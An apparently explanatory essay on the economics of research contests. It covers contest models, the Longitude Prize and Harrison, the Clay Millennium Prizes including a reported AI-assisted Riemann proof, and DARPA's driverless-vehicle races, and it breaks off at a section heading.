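# The economics of research contests: prizes, tournaments and the incentives they create

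## What a research contest is and how economists model it

A research contest rewards researchers according to the rank or success of their results, regardless of how much money or time they spent. Keller's review of the theory of innovation tournaments gives two examples. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for the best locomotive. In the early 1990s Whirlpool beat Frigidaire, the other finalist from a field of fourteen, in a contest for a refrigerator that would use 25 to 50 percent less electricity and no ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons. The sponsor of a contest sets the rules and pays the prize. Economists use "effort" for every resource a contestant puts in, including labour, computing time and borrowed money.

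*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) analyses the commercial version of a research contest, in which a firm posts a technical problem to a population of independent solvers and pays whoever sends back the best solution. The theory starts from the question of why the firm might prefer a contest to hiring one of the solvers.

### Why pay by rank

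Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, gave what has become the standard explanation for why a sponsor would use a contest instead of an ordinary contract. The sponsor cannot see how hard a researcher works and cannot prove to a court how good the result is. If the sponsor pays for hours, the researcher can coast. If the sponsor promises more money for a better result, the sponsor can later call a good result mediocre and keep the money. A fixed prize for the best entry avoids both problems. The sponsor owes the same sum whoever wins, so it gains nothing by understating the quality of the work, and a court need only check that the prize was paid. The argument is weaker for a prize that depends on reaching a standard, since the sponsor can claim that nobody reached it. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) studies the same problem under two further conditions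 that make it worse. The inventor cannot profit by selling the invention on the market, and the buyer cannot collect money from suppliers in advance.

Paying by rank also requires less measurement than paying in proportion to quality, because a judge has to know only which entry is better, not by how much. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, argued that payment by rank is better wherever order is easier to observe than output, and offered this as a reason why firms pay salespeople by the sale but make executives compete for promotion.

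An inducement prize is a prize that a sponsor announces in advance for reaching a stated goal. A grant is money that a funder pays before the work is done, based on a proposal. Under a contract, a researcher agrees to deliver specified work for a set price or for reimbursement of costs. A patent gives an inventor a temporary legal right to stop others from using the invention, so the reward depends on what customers will pay. Real schemes mix these. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, found that when nobody can verify research effort, the best way to reward a valuable idea is mainly to give the innovator an advantage in winning the contract to carry it out, with cash as a supplement.

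Contests also differ in whether they fix the closing date or the standard of quality. A tournament ends on a set date and the quality of entries varies, while a race ends whenever someone first reaches a set standard. Keller, following Taylor, notes that a bigger prize should therefore lead to a better winning entry in a tournament and an earlier one in a race.

Much of modern computing research runs on shared tasks, contests in which an organiser gives many teams the same research problem and data and ranks them by a common score. A public leaderboard shows the ranking while the contest is still running. The organiser usually computes the final score on a hidden test set, data that contestants never see, because a team that can see the test can fit its entry to the test's peculiarities. Scoring partly solves the sponsor's problem by turning quality into a number that anyone can check. The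 number is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that the sponsor wants, and contestants have an incentive to raise their scores without improving that quality.

### The lottery contest

A formal model of a contest, as Corchón describes it in *The theory of contests*, consists of a set of contestants, the efforts they can choose, a prize, a cost of effort, and a contest success function, which converts everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning. Three such functions dominate the literature, according to Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) in *Experimental Research on Contests*, and they differ mostly in how much luck affects who wins.

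The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the simplest model in 1980 to describe people who spend money to win favours from government. Each dollar of effort works like a raffle ticket. A contestant who puts in 30 percent of all the effort has a 30 percent chance of the prize, so the contestant who works hardest is the most likely to win but may well lose. The model can also describe research, if the number of attempts is proportional to effort and every attempt is equally likely to turn out the best. A team that makes 30 of the 100 attempts then wins 30 percent of the time.

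Suppose that *n* identical contestants compete for a prize worth *V* and measure effort in dollars. One who spends *x*, while the rivals together spend *Y*, expects to gain

*V* · *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

A further dollar raises the chance of winning by *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)², and so brings in *V* · *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² on average. The contestant goes on spending until that return has fallen to exactly one dollar. Since the rivals are identical, all settle on the same amount, which makes *Y* equal to (*n* − 1)*x* and the total equal to *nx*. Putting these into the condition gives *V*(*n* − 1)*x* / (*n*²*x*²) = 1, and therefore

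*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*².

Everyone wins with probability 1/*n*. Subtracting the spending from *V*/*n* leaves each an expected gain of *V*/*n*². For a prize of $100,000 the results are these:

| Rivals | Each spends | All together spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $16,000 | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

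If two rivals each spend $25,000, neither can gain by spending more or less. If one raises its spending to $35,000, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 58 percent, but its expected gain drops to $23,333. If it instead cuts its spending to $15,000, its expected gain drops to $22,500.

As the number of contestants grows, each one's effort falls, total effort rises, and the contestants' gains shrink almost to zero. The gains in the last column also limit entry. People who could earn $1,000 doing something else will keep joining until there are ten contestants.

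That limit depends on contestants judging their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) treats overconfidence as an overestimate of how much one's own effort counts, and ties its effect to the number of players. If every contestant in the running example believes that each dollar of their own counts double, two contestants spend less than they would with correct beliefs, about $22,200 each, because both feel safely ahead. Ten contestants spend more than they would with correct beliefs, about $14,900 each, or $149,000 in all for a $100,000 prize, and each still expects to come out ahead.

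The ratio formula also has a weakness, because it implies that when one contestant withdraws, the odds between any two of the others stay the same. Corchón constructs a small football league where this is false. One team wins the title half the time when a certain rival plays and every time when that rival doesn't. Research contests may well be similar, because the exit of a team pursuing a particular approach need not help all the others equally.

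### More luck and less of it

Tullock's general version raises each contestant's effort to a power *r* before taking the ratio, and *r* determines how much luck matters. When *r* is zero, effort makes no difference and the winner is drawn at random. When *r* is one, the contest is the raffle above. As *r* grows, small leads in effort turn into near-certain wins. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) interprets *r* as how well the sponsor observes effort. On this reading, the sponsor has some control over luck and can raise *r* by hiring more careful judges or scoring entries on a larger test set. For moderate values of *r*, each contestant exerts effort *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², which is proportional to *r*.

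Lazear and Rosen reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They were thinking about careers, and about the puzzle of a vice-president whose salary triples on the day of promotion to president. Nobody's skills triple in a day. The high salary makes sense as a prize that had kept all the vice-presidents working. In their rank-order tournament each of two contestants produces an output equal to effort plus a random term, and the larger output wins, by however small a margin. Write *W*₁ for the winner's prize, *W*₂ for the loser's, and *C*′ for the cost of one more unit of effort. In equilibrium

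*C*′ = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) · *g*(0).

The factor *g*(0) measures how likely it is that luck leaves two equally hard-working contestants in a near tie. Extra effort changes the result only in near ties, so contestants have little reason to work harder when luck varies widely and near ties are rare. With normally distributed luck of standard deviation σ, *g*(0) is 1/(2σ√π), so if σ doubles, the sponsor has to double the gap between the prizes to get the same effort. Effort here depends only on that gap. Prizes of $100,000 and nothing produce the same effort as prizes of $120,000 and $20,000, though the more generous pair will persuade more people to enter. Lazear and Rosen add that a fixed standard can replace the opponent without changing effort.

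They also showed that, when workers do not mind risk, competition among employers leads to prizes that produce the same effort as paying each worker the full value of their output. The proof assumes that the employer sells the loser's output as well as the winner's, which is often not true of research sponsors.

Both models depend on luck. Lazear and Rosen remark that contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part. In Tullock's version with two rivals, the solution in which each spends a fixed amount fails once *r* passes 2, because both would then expect to lose money. When luck is removed entirely, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays their own costs. No fixed level of effort is stable. If both rivals spend $40,000 on a $100,000 prize, either can win it all by adding a dollar, and as the bids near $100,000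 the one about to lose would do better to spend nothing. Each therefore has to be unpredictable. A contestant who spends *x* wins the prize, *V*, whenever the rival has spent less, and all amounts can be equally attractive only if the chance of that is *x*/*V*. Each rival therefore picks at random between zero and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. They spend $50,000 each on average, double the figure for the lottery, and neither expects to gain anything.

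Laboratory subjects follow these predictions only loosely. In the experiments that Chowdhury and colleagues survey, people typically spend more than the equilibrium amount in lottery contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two players, but not necessarily in rank-order tournaments or two-player auctions. Their spending in all-pay auctions clusters at the high and low ends. Explanations include simple mistakes and the pleasure of winning. Economists rely on laboratory experiments because in most real contests outsiders can see who won but not what anyone spent. The models' predictions about the direction of an effect, such as more luck reducing effort, are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts they predict.

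### What the sponsor wants

Whether ten contestants are better than two in the table above depends on how much of their work benefits the sponsor. Ten contestants do $90,000 worth of work in total, which suits a sponsor who benefits from all of it, as a research field might if the contest trains newcomers. A sponsor who will use only one entry gets $9,000 worth of work from a field of ten, compared with $25,000 from a field of two.

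*When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) lists the objectives that theorists have studied: total performance, the performance of the top few, the best single performance, and performance measured against a threshold. The advice to a sponsor can reverse depending on which objective it chooses. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) models a sponsor that has a fixed budget and can shortlist the ablest applicants. To maximize the highest individual effort, the sponsor should admit two people and offer one prize. To maximize total effort when costs rise in proportion to effort, it should admit a share of the applicants (never above about 32 percent in a large field) and split the money equally among everyone on the shortlist except whoever finishes last.

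How much a sponsor loses by discarding all but the winning entry depends on the model. In a lottery contest among ten identical contestants, the winner does a tenth of the work. In *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) studied an all-pay contest among people who differ in skill and know only their own. They proved that the best entry contains, on average, at least half of the total quality submitted, however many people enter, because skilled contestants expect to win and work hard while the unskilled hold back.

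These models assume that effort produces quality fairly reliably, which can be wrong for an unsolved problem. Suppose that each of ten approaches has a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others. Ten teams that each try a different approach have an 89 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 20 percent if they all try the same approach with the same total effort. The gain from many independent attempts is the benefit of parallel search, while duplication is work that adds nothing because someone else has done it or is doing it. A sponsor with an unsolved problem therefore wants variety, and may accept ten less thorough efforts where a sponsor with a routine engineering problem would prefer two thorough ones. Rules that leave some of the outcome to luck can help attract entrants. *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* (2017) concludes that all-pay auctions draw the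 best work from the strongest players, while the milder competition of a Tullock contest attracts more players and a more diverse set of them. However, diverse players may still all choose the same method.

Some sponsors care more about the contestants than the entries, because they mean to hire the winner or fund the winner's next project. A lucky entry is worth as much as a skilful one to a sponsor who will use it, but it is a poor reason to hire the person who made it. Ryvkin and Ortmann (2008), in *The Predictive Power of Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, measured a contest by the probability that the best player wins, and showed how that depends on the number of players, the noise and the spread of ability. Corchón's formulas for unequal rivals imply that someone who can do the same work at half the cost wins a two-person lottery contest only two times in three, whereas the most skilled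 entrant always wins in Chawla and colleagues' all-pay contest.

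## The Longitude Prize: who judges a prize and whether the sponsor pays

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its east–west position, at sea. That was more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025), an article on a new history of the scheme. The offer was a threshold prize, which the sponsor pays only if an entry reaches a fixed standard. Taylor's argument that a fixed prize keeps the sponsor honest is weak for threshold prizes. The clockmaker John Harrison beat the strictest accuracy standard in 1764 but did not receive the last of his money until 1773. Historians still disagree about whether the judges treated him unfairly.

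### What Parliament promised

Sailors could work out their latitude from the height of the Sun or stars. For longitude they also needed to know the time at a distant reference point. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so if it is 3 p.m. in London when it is noon on board, the ship is 45 degrees west of London. A clock that has drifted by two minutes puts the calculated position half a degree out, which is 30 nautical miles at the equator. No clock of 1714 could keep time that well on a rolling ship. The main alternative, the lunar-distance method, used the Moon's movement against the stars as the clock, and required accurate tables and a lot of arithmetic.

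Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to within 60 nautical miles, £15,000 for 40 miles and £20,000 for 30 miles. Half of the money was due once a majority of the commissioners agreed that the method kept ships safe within 80 miles of dangerous shores. The other half was due once a ship had used the method to sail from Britain to the West Indies within the error limit. On a six-week crossing, the £20,000 prize allowed a clock error of just under three seconds a day. The Act also required the method to prove "practicable and useful at sea" but did not specify a test for this.

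Parliament named about two dozen commissioners, including admirals, politicians and professors of mathematics, to judge the Longitude Prize. The 1714 Act gave them no institutional identity, as Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* explains, and they did not meet as a group until 1737. People later called them the Board of Longitude.

### Harrison's watch

The commissioners made their first grant at that first meeting, to Harrison, whose first sea clock had been on a trial voyage to Lisbon. Harrison did not ask for the West Indies trial that could have won the prize, and spent another 24 years on research. History Today's *Longitude* cites newly found documents indicating that the clock reached Lisbon with an error far too large to win, which would explain his decision. Over those 24 years the Board gave Harrison £3,250 in interim awards, according to Oikofuge's *Two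 books about longitude*. These worked like progress prizes, the smaller prizes a sponsor pays for partial results during a contest, although some of the money was closer to a grant for the next clock.

Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4, sailed to Jamaica in 1761 in the care of his son William. It was about five seconds out on arrival, after 81 days. The commissioners did not accept the result. Nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to check the watch against it, and Harrison had not declared beforehand how much the watch gained or lost each day, which a navigator needs to know to correct the reading. They advanced £2,500 and asked for a second trial.

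The second trial needed more preparation, and the commissioners sent the astronomers Nevil Maskelyne and Charles Green to Barbados to determine the island's longitude by astronomical observation. The Cambridge Digital Library collection also has letters about an observatory to be built at Portsmouth and the several locks on the box that held the watch. H4 reached Barbados in 1764 after seven weeks with an error of 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 miles, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. That was less than a third of the error allowed for the full £20,000.

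In 1765 Parliament passed a new Act that split the reward. Harrison would get the first £10,000 (less the £2,500 already advanced) once he had explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers. He would get the second £10,000 when other watches of the same design proved as good. Harrison received the first half that October. The Board paid another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, £450 to copy H4, and the copy later performed very well on James Cook's second voyage. Harrison, by then in his late seventies, built a fifth timekeeper, got King George III to test it, and petitioned Parliament. In 1773 Parliament voted him £8,750.

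| Date | Payment to Harrison | Condition or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1737–1761 | £3,250 | Interim awards for work in progress |
| After the Jamaica trial | £2,500 | Advance on the full reward |
| 1765 | £7,500 | Disclosure of the design and surrender of the timekeepers |
| 1773 | £8,750 | Vote of Parliament after Harrison's petition |

Harrison received at least £22,000 over 36 years, more than the advertised prize, but the delay reduced its value. At 5 percent interest, the £8,750 he received nine years after the Barbados trial was worth about £5,600 at the time of the trial.

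The dispute was over whether one excellent watch amounted to a method. Harrison had spent years on H4, and a navy with hundreds of ships needed something that ordinary watchmakers could produce at an affordable price. Dava Sobel's *Longitude* (1995) made famous the story that Maskelyne favoured the rival lunar method and used his position as Astronomer Royal to obstruct Harrison. Oikofuge contrasts this with the work of the historians Derek Howse, Richard Dunn and Rebekah Higgitt, who stress how long the Board had supported Harrison before the dispute. The commissioners' objection was reasonable, since a watch that only one old man can make is of limited use at sea, but their timing is harder to defend. They had half a century to say how an inventor could show that a method was practicable, and Parliament spelled out the condition only after Harrison had passed its numerical test.

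Contributors to the lunar method also received money. The 1765 Act provided for payments to the mathematician Leonhard Euler and to the widow of the astronomer Tobias Mayer, who received £3,000 for her husband's tables of the Moon. A winner-take-all prize, in which the sponsor pays only the first-placed entry, would have left one of the two approaches with nothing. Navigators used both for decades, because lunar observations could check a watch that had gone wrong in mid-ocean.

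### Judges and measurements

The Act combined a measurement, the error in miles, with a judgment about usefulness. Most later prizes rely mainly on one or the other. A measured standard can reward only what the sponsor chose in advance to measure. Judges can also consider cost, ease of use or originality, and can recognise a good solution of a kind nobody expected, which is why sponsors tend to use them for open-ended work such as AI safety research.

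Prizes lead to disputes whether judges or a measurement decides the winner. The loser can question the judges' competence or motives, as Harrison questioned Maskelyne's. If the prize depends on a measurement, either the loser or the sponsor can question the instruments, as the commissioners did after Jamaica. The measurement may also be a poor proxy for what the sponsor wants. H4, for example, was accurate, but that did not show whether another watchmaker could build one.

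The commissioners also had a statistical reason to want a second voyage. Suppose a mediocre watch has a 20 percent chance of passing one trial by luck, because its errors cancel out, and a good watch has a 90 percent chance. If the sponsor requires two independent passes, the mediocre watch passes both 4 percent of the time and the good one 81 percent. A second trial removes most of the lucky winners and relatively few of the good watches, but it requires another voyage and a delay of a year or more.

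Judging can cost more than the prizes. Howse calculated, in figures that Cambridge Digital Library reproduces, that the Board spent about £157,000 between 1714 and 1828:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rewards | £53,000 |
| Publications (which brought back £26,000) | £45,000 |
| Overheads and salaries | £36,000 |
| Expeditions and experiments | £23,000 |

Expeditions, experiments and staff cost £59,000, more than the rewards. That total overstates the cost of judging Harrison, since most of the salaries date from the Board's last 25 years, when it had many other duties. Modern sponsors report running costs that are similar or higher relative to the prize money. James English, a scholar of cultural prizes, told the consultancy McKinsey in 2009 that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 a year or more to run, including publicity. Scoring entries by computer against a hidden test set costs almost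 nothing per entry, although someone still has to collect the test data and keep them secret.

### The temptation not to pay

Suppose a sponsor promises $100,000 for a method that works, and can use any method it is shown, even if it doesn't pay. The sponsor wants contestants to believe the promise so that they do the work. Once they have done it, the sponsor can save $100,000 by announcing that the method falls short. If outsiders can't judge the method for themselves, they can't tell whether the refusal is honest.

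Contestants who doubt that the sponsor will pay will do less work. In the two-person lottery contest for $100,000, each rival's spending falls from $25,000 to $15,000 if both think the chance of payment is only 60 percent. An honest sponsor loses as much effort as a dishonest one if contestants can't tell them apart.

A prize that must be awarded removes the sponsor's temptation to disparage the entries, as Taylor argued, because doing so saves no money. The sponsor may still favour a friend, but has no financial reason to. However, it loses its protection against paying for worthless work. AIP notes that the search for longitude acquired a reputation for crankishness, like the search for perpetual motion. Had Parliament promised £20,000 to the best proposal received by 1720, it would have had to pay a crank or whichever rival had the least bad proposal. Threshold prizes make most sense for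 problems that may go unsolved for a long time, but those are also the problems where contestants have the most effort at risk if the sponsor backs out.

Sponsors can make a threshold prize more credible in several ways. They can deposit the money with a third party, who returns it only if the prize goes unclaimed for a set period, or let outsiders judge. A sponsor that refuses a deserving winner also loses entrants in its later contests, which matters far more to a society that gives prizes every year than to a parliament with one large prize. Progress prizes divide the money, so the sponsor never has much to gain from any one refusal. The sponsor can also promise to buy the invention. If the Board had offered a fixed price for each watch that passed a test, it would not have needed to argue about whether anyone else could make them, since it would have paid only for watches that existed.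 Che, Iossa and Rey's finding that the follow-on contract is usually a better reward than cash also supports this approach.

Harrison's case is weaker evidence of a sponsor cheating than it looks, because the commissioners were spending public money and could not keep what they saved. They probably feared blame for paying £20,000 for a fluke more than blame for delay. That fear would make judges too strict even if the sponsor were willing to pay, though the reason for the delay may matter little to an inventor waiting for the money.

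The modern Longitude Prize went more smoothly. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, launched it in 2014 after a public vote chose antibiotic resistance as the problem. Nesta wanted a quick, cheap test that would help doctors prescribe the right antibiotic or none. In June 2024, a judging panel awarded £8 million to Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company whose test can detect a bacterial urinary infection in 15 minutes and identify a suitable antibiotic within 45. The sponsor paid one winner in full. It's harder to say what the prize caused, because the test grew out of university research in Uppsala and the company could also expect to sell it.

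### Do prizes produce inventions?

The longitude case has the same difficulty, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the 1714 Act. In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, Burton and Nicholas (2017) assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers, or sea clocks. They argue that the prize drew in key inventors and that the progress payments helped to finance research. The inventors also patented heavily, which the prize rules allowed, and the patents made their designs public. The 2015 draft, which Nicholas (2015) posted under the same title, includes evidence less favourable to the prize. The timing of the Board's payments had no systematic effect on how many inventors entered or patented, and patents rose after the Board closed, as makers refined the chronometer step by step. The two accounts are compatible if the payments helped Harrison continue his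 work but did not attract anyone else.

The best quantitative evidence comes from farm machinery. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the annual competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, covering nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries. For part of this period, the Society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule. This helps separate the effect of prizes from the possibility that the Society offered them in fields that were already booming. Under the rotation, prizes still went with more entries and more patents. Medals mattered more than cash, and in one version of the analysis each additional medal came with an 8 percent rise in patents.

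Competitors spent about three times as much on developing their machines as the Society paid out. In the lottery model, contestants with correct beliefs never spend more in total than the prize is worth to them, so the money alone can't explain this. Either they were badly overconfident or, more likely, a medal was worth a great deal in sales. That also limits how widely the result applies, because a plough manufacturer could advertise its medal, while someone working on a problem with no customers gets only the cash and the honour. Still, up to 2022 hardly anyone else had tried to isolate the causal effect of an inducement prize on the amount of invention. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

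In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (2013), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas studied the Great Exhibition of 1851 at London's Crystal Palace, where juries gave medals to exhibits already on display. The medals were retroactive prizes, meaning that they rewarded work already done and the sponsor had not fixed the criteria beforehand. In US patent records, patenting in the prize-winning technologies then rose by about 40 percent relative to technologies exhibited without winning. Juries may have picked technologies in which patenting was about to rise anyway, so Moser and Nicholas checked for earlier trends.

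Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi (2021) found effects of similar size in modern science. They matched topics associated with 405 scientific prizes to similar topics without a prize and compared the two groups' growth before and after the award. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40 percent more publications and 37 percent more newcomers than their matches. Some of those newcomers must have left other topics, so the gain to science as a whole is smaller than the gain to the topic.

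The economic historian Zorina Khan, the leading sceptic, complains in one paper that policy-makers often justify prizes with historical stories that nobody has examined. In *Premium Inventions* (2011), she compared patents and prizes in Britain and the United States between 1750 and 1930. She found that an elite education did much to determine which notable British inventors won prizes. This suggests that judges were rewarding social standing.

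Khan's later work on the Society of Arts in London explains how excluding patented inventions can keep good inventors away from a prize. The Society gave out thousands of prizes and for a long time refused to consider patented inventions. Inventors with commercially valuable inventions therefore patented them and stayed away, so the prizes went to less valuable ones. The Society eventually called its own efforts "futile" and began lobbying for stronger patents, according to a summary quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017). This fits quite well with Burton and Nicholas, since the Board of Longitude let inventors both compete for the prize and patent their work, and good inventors took part.

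Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that prizes are better at encouraging refinements than breakthroughs. The farm competitions support this claim, although chronometer-makers did much of their refining after the Board was abolished. Lists of famous prizes can't settle the question, because prizes that nobody won are easy to forget and hard to find. AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, compiled a table of inducement prizes in which nearly every entry has a winner, but the group spent 10 to 12 hours on it and calls it incomplete. The table also dates the longitude prize to 1714–1735, a period that ends decades before Harrison built the watch that won him the money.

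### The Riemann hypothesis and the Clay prizes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman put a proof online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he turned it down. AI then sped up progress. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that in September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, produced with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

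Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the proof is correct. Few research results come closer to an objectively scored entry, but the Clay prize is still awarded by judges.

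Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), adopted in 2018, a solution must appear in a refereed publication of worldwide standing. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally have accepted the solution. Even if a journal had printed the proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have paid before November 2028. Alpöge had published no explanatory paper by late November and said the full text was 60,000 pages long, which few referees would agree to read. The institute can relax its publication requirements if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. It could perhaps do so for a computer-checked proof, though the two-year wait would still apply.

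The rules only weakly commit the institute to pay. It can decline to award a prize even for a solution that meets every condition. The institute alone interprets the rules, its decisions are final, it gives rejected authors no explanation, and it normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. A contestant who cared mainly about the money would have good reason to value the prize at less than its stated amount. Mathematicians have worked on these problems anyway, and Perelman's refusal of the prize suggests that the fame of solving one is the main incentive.

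Credit may be harder to settle than correctness. The rules allow awards to one person or to several solvers and their heirs, but they don't cover a proof produced largely by software. The institute would have to decide whether the person who directed the model is the solver. It can also include people whose earlier work was crucial to the solution, and it can award nothing if it can't settle the attribution. Another mathematician complicated the question further by responding to Anthropic's announcement with a paper of fewer than 1,000 pages, after more than a decade's work on the hypothesis.

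The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the proof a moment of enormous historic significance but announced no prize. It said that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The 2018 rules require a complete solution and general acceptance, and list articles, conferences and awards as signs of acceptance, but they don't mention understanding. A mathematician could accept the proof because a computer has checked it, without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Harrison's judges raised much the same objection when they had a watch that worked and wanted a design that others could use. The institute has a good reason to want more than correctness, since it set the prizes partly to deepen human understanding of mathematics, but like Parliament in 1765, it has spelled out the requirement after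 the result came in.

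## DARPA's driverless-vehicle races: open prizes compared with grants and contracts

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the American military, usually pays companies and universities before they do the work. In 2004 it instead offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. The result of a timed race was much less open to dispute than the performance of Harrison's watch had been. DARPA held a second desert race in 2005 and a race through mock city streets in 2007. Some teams in the 2007 race had development money from DARPA, but all the teams competed for the same prizes.

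### The desert races

DARPA's first race drew 106 applications, and 15 vehicles attempted the course, according to the agency's report to Congress (DARPA 2006). The best of them, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 of the 142 miles, and nobody won the $1 million prize. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race nineteen months later. It drew 195 applicants, and 23 vehicles started on a 132-mile course. Five finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes. A Carnegie Mellon vehicle took about 11 minutes longer and earned nothing, because the contest was winner-take-all.

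DARPA gave the teams the exact route only two hours before the start, so the course worked like a hidden test set.

The 2004 and 2005 races were nineteen months apart, too short a time for cheaper lasers or faster computers to explain most of the improvement. DARPA judged that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically capable of finishing, so the teams with the best software won. However, 35 of the 2005 applicants had also applied in 2004, and some of their improvement came from experience.

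The teams spent far more than they could win. Route Fifty's *Grand Challenge Wrapup* (2004) reports that staging the first race cost about $13 million, including the prize, and that DARPA's director, Tony Tether, estimated the agency was getting four or five times that amount in research from the teams. That would be $52 million to $65 million of effort for a $1 million prize. Tether had an incentive to give a high figure, but even if his estimate was ten times too high, the teams spent at least five times the prize. As in the farm-machinery competitions, they must have been competing mostly for something other than the sponsor's cash.

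The 2005 race also suggests that the prize money was not the main motive for taking part. The 43 semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members, who would have received less than $2,000 each if DARPA had divided the $2 million prize equally among them. Stanford's main supporters included a Volkswagen research laboratory, a venture capital firm and Red Bull, which presumably wanted publicity more than a share of the prize.

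Tether said in Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) that it hadn't mattered to DARPA whether anybody completed the first course. He wanted more people to work on navigation software. A sponsor with that aim benefits from losing entries too, and DARPA tried to collect what the losers had learned. After the 2004 race it planned small contracts for teams that shared their innovations, and in 2005 it published every semi-finalist's technical paper. Team DAD got only 26 miles in the 2005 race, but its vehicle carried a new rotating sensor made of 64 lasers. Velodyne, the company behind the sensor, sold later versions to most of the teams that finished in 2007. The prize rules didn't reward Team DAD for the sensor, so its reward had to come from customers.

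### Funded and unfunded teams in 2007

DARPA had barred the 2005 teams from charging any of their expenses to a government contract. For the 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, teams could enter without development money or submit a proposal for up to $1 million of it, in exchange for limited government rights to use the technology. Lockheed Martin's *Philadelphia Based Autonomous Car Finishes DARPA's International Urban Challenge Competition* (2007) reports that eleven teams got development money, and only if they reached technical milestones. The payments were therefore something between a grant and a contract. The other 78 teams got no development money.

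| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Prizes offered | $1 million | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Development money | None | None | Up to $11 million |

In the 2007 Urban Challenge, the vehicles had to merge, park, pass and cross intersections among other traffic. DARPA invited 35 of the 89 applicants to the qualifying event. About 150 officials carrying the California Driver Handbook judged the driving, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). DARPA had therefore gone back to relying partly on judges. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000.

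All three prize winners in the 2007 Urban Challenge had development money from DARPA, as did MIT and Cornell, which also finished. The only other finisher was Little Ben, an unfunded car from a Philadelphia team led by the University of Pennsylvania. Five of the eleven funded teams finished, compared with one of the 78 unfunded ones.

This is weak evidence that the money helped. DARPA chose the funded teams because it expected them to do well, with good reason. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had both completed the 2005 course without DARPA's money, and Virginia Tech had entered two vehicles in that race. The funded teams would probably have beaten the rest even if the money had been useless. The 78 also include many teams that barely got started. PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge*, by an unfunded team from Princeton University, records that only 53 teams got as far as a site visit. Unfunded teams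 could also have rich backers. Lockheed Martin, for example, paid for its own work on Little Ben.

DARPA could evidently identify strong teams. In 2005 its staff scored each team's five-minute video, then visited and scored the most promising teams, and both sets of scores correlated with how well the vehicles later performed. But those vehicles could already drive, whereas a panel that awards grants usually has only a proposal to judge. To measure the effect of its funding, DARPA would have had to choose at random which proposals of similar quality to fund, then compare the funded teams with the others.

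The number of applicants is just as hard to interpret. Congress let DARPA's authority to pay cash prizes lapse in 2006, and New Atlas reported that the agency planned to award trophies until a senior Pentagon official approved cash. PAVE's *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked* gives the deadline for unfunded teams as 13 October, when only trophies were on offer. Applications fell from 195 in 2005 to 89, but city driving was also a harder problem, and newcomers could see that they would face eleven rivals with up to $1 million each. Perhaps more surprisingly, 78 teams signed up when the only prize was a trophy.

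### Who knows the costs

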